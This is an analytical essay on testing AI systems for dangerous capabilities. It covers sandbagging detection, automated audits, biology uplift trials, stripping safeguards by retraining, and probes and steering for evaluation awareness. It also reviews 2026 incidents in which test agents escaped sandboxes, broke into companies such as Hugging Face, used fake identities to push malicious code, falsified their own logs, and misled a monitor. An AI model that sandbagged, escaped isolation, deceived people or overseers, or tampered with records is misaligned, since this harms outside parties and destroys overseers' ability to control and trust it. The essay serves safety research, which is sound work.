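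The harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did. Cedar gained less than Yew. Different models also responded to different prompts, so comparing them with the trusted model made the results even harder to interpret. The method had one clear success with the other sandbagger, Oak, which gained eight percentage points on the hacking exercises, the only tasks on which it was sandbagging.

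If a model does better with better prompts, that is good evidence that it can do the work, but poor evidence that it underperformed on purpose before, because an honest model may also have been performing below its best.

### Red-teaming and automated audits

Expert red-teamers can follow up an odd answer, change tactics and judge whether advice would work in practice. Developers rely on them heavily but publish little about their methods. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that many red-teaming campaigns take place in private and are reported in summaries too short for anyone to reproduce the work.

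They have a more basic objection to how red-teamers define success. An exercise usually ends once the model produces harmful content, and nobody then checks whether a person could use that content or could have found it with a search engine. A positive result therefore shows that protections can fail, but not how much more harm anyone could do as a result. Expert opinion doesn't fully settle that question. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, in which biosecurity experts differed widely on how much AI increases the danger.

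*Automated audits* replace some of the experts with language models. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user, and another judges how the tested model behaved. This makes it possible to try thousands of situations. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did slightly worse overall on such an audit than Claude Opus 5, but better than Claude Mythos 5. It was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe users who claimed authorisation it could not verify.

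Anthropic could compare the audit's findings with how Mythos 5.1 behaved in real work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, the model got around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started other agents with permission checks switched off. The audit had found a similar weakness about authorisation. An audit can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in real use, because the audit's designers choose the situations.

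The auditor also affects the result. In Petri, a widely used audit program, the auditor makes up the result of every action the tested model takes. *ANCHOR* (2026) instead has commercial coding agents take real actions in a live environment. Its audits drew out far more harmful behaviour than Petri's from the same models. But ANCHOR also uses an auditor trained specially for the job, so real actions may account for only part of the difference. A developer may therefore report a low rate of misbehaviour because its auditor is weak.

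Automated judges need checking as well. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits of whether agents go further than their users want, and how people checked three of the automated judges. For each judge, the reviewers read ten audits: four it had marked as bad behaviour, three it had cleared and three borderline. They did not know the judge's verdict or which model they were looking at.

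Two judges agreed with the reviewers in every case the reviewers could decide, and the third agreed in seven out of ten. The researchers attribute the three disagreements mainly to human misreading of the marking instructions, which shows that the human check can be wrong too. A judge that errs in a tenth of such cases would still have about a 35% chance of agreeing in all ten. The researchers therefore say the exercise can catch a badly faulty judge but has too few cases to measure a small error rate.

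### Uplift trials with people

An uplift trial measures what red-teaming leaves out, the difference that a model makes to what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people who have only ordinary tools such as search engines, people who also have the AI, and the AI working alone. If *H* is the performance of people without AI, *A* that of the AI alone and *HA* that of people using the AI, they define

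uplift: *U* = *HA* / *H*

synergy: *S* = *HA* / max(*H*, *A*)

An uplift of 5 means that people do five times as well with the AI as without it. If nobody can do the task without the AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a separate warning because the AI has made the task possible. A synergy below 1 means that people and the AI together do worse than the better of the two does alone.

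Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a trial with all three comparisons. The tasks, done on a computer ("in silico"), covered eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently failing to get, or to recognise, the models' best answers.

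Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a factor of 5, because a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. To claim a model is safe, a developer should show that the uplift is below a limit fixed in advance.

Volunteers can't try to make a real weapon, so researchers give them a harmless task that requires similar skills. The result is informative only if performance on that task predicts performance on the dangerous one, which nobody can check directly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks.

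### From virology questions to the laboratory

The best-documented case of testers following up a worrying screening result with a deeper test is in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities (METR, 2026). But good written answers might be of little use to people who have never worked in a laboratory, so the research group Active Site ran a trial that put novices in one.

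*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people from around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

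The core sequence had three tasks, chosen to resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

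Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

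The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected, a rise in the success rate from about 19% without AI to 40% with it. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder for novices than either group expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

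Hong and colleagues then looked at the individual tasks, where more people had succeeded.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They devised this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less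 weight than the main result.

These findings don't refute the written tests. Experts wrote the questions behind the o3 result in technical language, and the model may well have known the answers. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and the AI group was no better than the other group at requesting the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

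The studies' results are fairly consistent. Language models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, and perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Novices obtain only part of the models' knowledge, and they can apply even less of it in the laboratory than on a computer.

The trial provides some reassurance about the models of 2025. The upper limit of both intervals is 2.62, well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect. This result applies to novices with four hours of training in using language models and eight weeks in the laboratory. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and more practised users might have got more help, though participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

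Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case or applying it to models with better tools around them. The trial's newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in the final week. By September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It based this on its own automated and human-run evaluations of the model. This doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a much later model and people who may know more than a novice.

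When a trial takes months, the models it tested are always old by the time the results appear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how much uplift tends to rise as scores on cheap benchmarks improve, and then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. The idea is sound, but there are so few large laboratory trials that the predictions would be based on little data.

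### Further training and the removal of safeguards

An uplift trial tests the model as it is, but someone who obtains the weights can also retrain it. This is the main worry about open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them or repair their safeguards once people have downloaded them. Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, data on dangerous subjects and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained some versions to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

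The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. The two scored about the same on additional tests by SecureBio. Training for hacking helped very little. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Without hints, both versions failed every exercise in a simulated network. They tended to fail for general reasons, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early on a promising approach.

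OpenAI released gpt-oss but not the retrained versions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. The study thus tested whether the model would remain tolerable after someone had attacked it, which is clearly a better question for an open-weight model than whether it was safe as released.

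The "worst case" that Wallace and colleagues report is the worst that one team managed in 2025. They list several reasons they may have fallen short of the true worst case, including small training sets and simple tools, and a later attacker will have better methods. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. They warn that if each release is judged only against existing models, small increases in danger could add up to a large one.

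Training was also the most effective method in the auditing game. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This restored both sandbaggers' full ability on that kind of task. The method exposed Cedar during the game, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points.

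But the same training also raised the scores of some harmless models. Baobab gained ten points on science questions, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. Even for a real sandbagger, the gain can overstate how much ability the model was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but its password raised the score by only 13, and the other 22 points came from ordinary learning.

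Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers use this kind of training before measuring dangerous capabilities. That may be enough for a decision about release, which depends on what the model can do. But a higher score after training is only weak evidence that the model was deceiving its developer, because training can also make a harmless model more capable.

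Two less demanding kinds of training worked less well. Training on one kind of task restored Cedar's performance on most others, but did not help Oak, which was sandbagging only on hacking tasks. Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve their performance on any task and made it worse on most. A developer therefore can't rule out sandbagging by testing a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests.

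Artificial sandbaggers may also be easier to unlock than real ones. A model that hides an ability for its own reasons might perform well whenever it detected that it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. And for open-ended work such as research, testers may have no correct solutions to train it on.

### Examining a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can search these for signs of something that doesn't appear in the model's output. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to use the activations to distinguish between two situations, such as honest and dishonest statements. It usually multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Running a probe leaves the model unchanged, but testers need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely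 get.

In the auditing game, probes for deception did better than anything else the blue team tried in the first phase. Cedar's scores were high across many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. The team saw this but still cleared Cedar because it did not trust the probes. It had some reason for distrust, because the probes did not work on Oak, and double negatives also set them off, which made the harmless model Baobab look deceptive. Maple, also harmless, looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations.

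Developers now use similar methods to look for evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. An evaluator would not get that warning from a model that noticed the test but didn't mention it.

Anthropic looked for such silent recognition in Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose system card it published in April 2026. An online summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports it in about 29% of the audit transcripts and suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide to real use. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the measurement caught nearly all of the recognition.

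Measuring this recognition does not show whether it affects behaviour, so Anthropic also used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model is working. To find a pattern for evaluation awareness, researchers can compare the activations in situations that look like tests with those in situations that don't. If *h* is a layer's activations, *v* is the pattern and *a* sets the strength, subtracting the pattern replaces *h* with *h* − *av*. If the model behaves worse afterwards, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

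When researchers suppressed this recognition, Mythos Preview cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. According to the summary, it still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic had earlier found a similar pattern in Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, based on its internal activity, again with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

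Steering may not remove all of the recognition, in which case the true effect would be larger than the measured one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when a prompt looked like a test, so that the marker could be used to check whether an intervention worked. A sentence in the instructions saying that this was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, while steering reduced it less. A sentence saying that the model was in real use had a much weaker effect, possibly because a model can be in real use and under evaluation at the same time.

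Steering can also produce bad behaviour that would never occur in real use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering can put a model into internal states that no prompt could produce. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude 4.5 model was almost never unsafe in standard tests but misbehaved in 8% of cases under one form of steering. Some of that 8% may reflect what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, and some may be caused by the steering itself. Because steering can hide misbehaviour as well as create it, the rate under steering could be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

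## What damage have tests of AI agents done?

A hacking test can harm people outside the laboratory, unlike a study of a model's activations, because testers instruct a capable model to attack something and give it the tools to do so. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI *agents*, models that work through long tasks by running programs, had attacked real companies or people during such tests. The testers describe the tests as routine measurements of capability, and all of the tests ran with some safeguards switched off.

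### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI names two models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. The company had trained the research model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. The agents ran without the filters and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Their sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents could fetch software from a shared server inside the company.

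They got out through that server. In May, agents in training runs began leaving files on it as notes to one another, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around then. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server.

On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the agents' activity crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and started closing the routes the agents had used. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

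By 8 July agents had regained internet access through a different, previously unknown flaw. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tasks. They found its users' login credentials exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they used these to break into the company's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its server workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took production credentials and some private data. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used an account belonging to another company's customer, and broke into someone's application on the cloud service Modal.

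Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, one of OpenAI's monitors detected suspicious activity because agents were now attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

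### The June alert as a positive result

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was a true positive. OpenAI followed it up and identified the right test and much of what the agents were doing, but the run continued.

Responders have a reason to discount such alerts, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack. Irregular is a security company that runs such tests for several developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitors also flag most of the legitimate attacks, while real breaches happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, a monitor that caught every breach and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other runs would raise at least 500 false alarms for each true one.

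OpenAI's responders had already overcome this difficulty, since they knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had planned. But their inquiry fell short in two ways. It apparently missed the administrator accounts that agents had created the day before, which were found only after the server crashed. And on-call staff made the decision to continue, apparently without a rule set in advance about which findings should stop a test. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

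The crash was a second, much stronger positive result. OpenAI repaired the flaws that agents had used, but this did not address whether they would look for others. Restarting with a few closely watched agents would have tested the repair at much less risk. Agents found another way out within about a day and used it before OpenAI learned that the repair had failed.

### METR's review

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One coordinating agent sent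 out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on.

METR and OpenAI explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they could already cheat, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they tried to find out how the scoring worked, which METR thinks was the main motive for the attack. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the scoring program would have accepted the flags.

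The difference matters for prevention. Testers can protect the places where they store the answers, which helps if agents are looking for those. But agents trying to find out how they will be marked could target any system that might hold a clue, including systems with no connection to the test.

METR also found that many agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Others worked on falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded in places, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but anyone running a test that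 relies on transcripts needs to find out whether they do.

METR's review was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it says those agents were often unreliable. METR did not check OpenAI's report or examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the public account of the June decision is mostly OpenAI's own.

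### Anthropic and a test that was online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment supplied by Irregular. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models had their normal safety training, but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

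In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, and Anthropic later added that it had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

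The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for a review by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs its search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

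In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise because they had been told there was no internet. In September, it withdrew this explanation and admitted it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

Anthropic based its new explanation partly on replays of the incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded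 that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that it pursued its task recklessly.

The replays also weakened one of the more reassuring findings from July. The internal model that had stopped on its own continued the attack in most of its replays, so it may have stopped in July by chance.

Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. Irregular had invented a company name for a scenario about a malicious employee and failed to notice that it matched a real website. The instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, but in a handful of cases, models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website in this way.

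Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, groups a case involving Meta's model Muse Spark with those that exposed weak test environments. Irregular does not name its affected customers, but says that the later disclosures about its environment all concern the same underlying issue. Several announcements may therefore describe the same failure.

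### AISI and deliberate internet access

AISI was comparing two simulated networks for hacking tests, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be switched off.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the real internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. One false account claimed to have checked the code and found it safe, and another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder's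 *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The episode lasted 34.5 hours.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it reports that some actions had limited effects and that several came close to causing harm. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. There is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

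The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened, so up to three days passed between the first unsanctioned action and the response.

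AISI initially gave several reasons why the agents misbehaved. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its limits. AISI had not told agents to avoid deceiving people or explained how they were allowed to use the internet. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. But in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

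In October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into the model's part in the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and studied how models reasoned in it. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated person was real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers repeatedly edited its summary of earlier events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but it attacked no less often.

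This result is stronger than Anthropic's September finding, in which unambiguous evidence did make Mythos 5 stop. The two teams replayed different incidents with different edits, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they make it hard to predict how much evidence would be enough in a new situation.

### Three ways past the boundary

OpenAI's agents broke through isolation that was in place. Irregular's testers thought their environment was isolated, but a configuration mistake meant it was not. AISI designed its environment to be permissive from the start. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AISI's case and the earlier ones.

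| Case | Barrier between agents and the internet | Longest time before the testers noticed | What led to the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A sandbox, which agents broke through | 8 days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face | Agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic and Irregular | None, by mistake | About seven months | Work on old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
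| AISI | None, by choice | About 3 days | An alert about outgoing traffic |

The most worrying cause for the future is models breaking out of isolation, because stronger models will be able to defeat stronger barriers. OpenAI could not have listed every route out in advance, since even the software's maker did not know about some of the flaws, but it could have assumed that unknown flaws existed.

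A mistaken configuration is much easier to prevent, because a tester can check from inside the environment whether the internet is reachable. Anthropic says careful checks of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Yet its incidents went undetected the longest, perhaps because people who believe a test is sealed have little reason to watch for traffic leaving it. The models used only basic techniques, so this kind of failure doesn't require an exceptionally capable model.

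AISI's permissive design relied on the models to respect limits that nobody had fully spelled out. OpenAI points out that the task prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not. The prompt did not say how agents could use the internet. Open access is useful in a test because attackers have it too. AISI knew that the connection was open and that this was a risk, but it did not watch the agents in real time.

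These causes can also occur together. The runs at Irregular had both an open connection and a fictional name that matched a real one, and some of AISI's runs had both open access and faulty instructions. In each case, two fairly ordinary mistakes or choices did more harm together than either would have done alone.

### Was the set-up or the model at fault?

Each of these incidents depended on a fault or a risky choice in the set-up. Anthropic believes, surely correctly, that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The set-up also influenced what the agents tried to do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

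In a preliminary experiment with a simulated version of ExploitGym, OpenAI found that using the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. This suggests that the same model can behave very differently in ordinary use than in tests.

However, the set-up cannot explain why some models misbehaved much more than others under similar conditions. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of a combined 44. If all the models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs would be about 1 in 3,000. But later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and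 the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

Replays support the same conclusion and avoid this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's October investigation, re-examined AISI's transcripts. Kumari reports that in replays from one point in the main transcript, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. In Anthropic's earlier replica of the booby-trapped package incident, the figures were about 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

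Irregular draws the opposite conclusion from its own case, arguing that the incident reveals nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model because the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily break into it. This is persuasive about capability but not about behaviour, because Opus 4.7 attacked the company behind the website even after recognising that the company was real. Because Irregular designed the test, it also has an interest in describing the failure as a simple oversight.

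OpenAI's own findings suggest that its incident was less a matter of bad luck than the company's description implies. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But agents had already reached the internet in May, during training. OpenAI also found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In some of these cases, the model had been rewarded for going out of bounds, so OpenAI had partly trained the behaviour that it later saw in the test.

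Both kinds of explanation can therefore be true, since damage required a set-up that made it possible and a model with a tendency to attempt it. If a faulty set-up had deceived a well-behaved model, the incident would be a false positive for harmful tendencies, whatever harm the model did. The replays suggest that for Mythos 5 it was mostly a true positive. Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed the danger, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

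Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse almost any behaviour by calling it unreal. Automated monitors can also wrongly dismiss bad behaviour for this reason. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated, and the monitor raised no alarm.

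The comparison between models is less certain because the replicas are simulations, and models may recognise them as such. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, but it is cautious about what this implies for the real world. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

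METR wants investigators to have the time and access to find the root causes of the behaviour. According to The Decoder, they would have to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's July figures come to one bad run in about 23,500, and AISI's to one in 12. The two organisations counted different things, so the almost 2,000-fold difference doesn't mean that AISI's tests were that much more dangerous.

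Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts. The server with attack code would probably not have counted by Anthropic's standard, because nobody contacted it.

The denominators differ even more. Anthropic counted all 141,006 runs, across many kinds of hacking test, in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In most of them, the model may never have had both an open connection and a target it couldn't reach. All of AISI's runs had open internet access and set the same hard challenge. A fair comparison would include only runs in which a model had both the opportunity to leave the test and a similar reason to do so, but neither organisation has published the number of such runs.

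The measured rate of incidents also depends on how thorough the search is. AISI checked 122 runs with automated scans and expert analysis. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search a much larger set, and missed one incident the first time. When incidents are rare, missing a few can change the rate considerably.

OpenAI's figures fit neither pattern. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents launched joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they recruited one another through the message board, so their decisions were not independent. If the first few agents had failed to find one another, the number might have been close to zero. Four of Anthropic's original six runs also came from the same scenario and hit the same company. There were therefore far fewer independent failures than runs or agents involved, and too few to give a reliable rate for any of the three.

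### What routine tests reveal about confirmatory ones

A confirmatory test may recreate many of the conditions behind these incidents, including the missing filters. Anthropic found that the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 would have prevented the three incidents it reported in July, but leaving the filters on would have defeated the purpose of the tests.

Stronger elicitation could increase the risk further, because the large token budgets that make a negative result more trustworthy also give an agent more time to escape its sandbox. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time than its products allow, and found that agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Anthropic's incidents occurred in runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular reports that breaches usually came late, often after hundreds of steps.

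On the other hand, a confirmatory test usually involves fewer runs than a broad screen, so people can watch each one more closely. It also follows a warning, and testers who suspect that a model is good at hacking have less excuse for assuming that it will stay inside an ordinary sandbox.

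## What other harms can deeper testing cause?

Three years before AI agents attacked real companies during tests, Shevlane and colleagues warned that testing would often expose a model to the outside world. They wrote that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread to other computers could let it do so. None of the 2026 incidents described above went that far. The paper also named three other hazards, for which the evidence is more mixed.

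| Hazard named in 2023 | What has happened since |
| --- | --- |
| Harm during a test | Agents broke into several companies and deceived people outside the tests |
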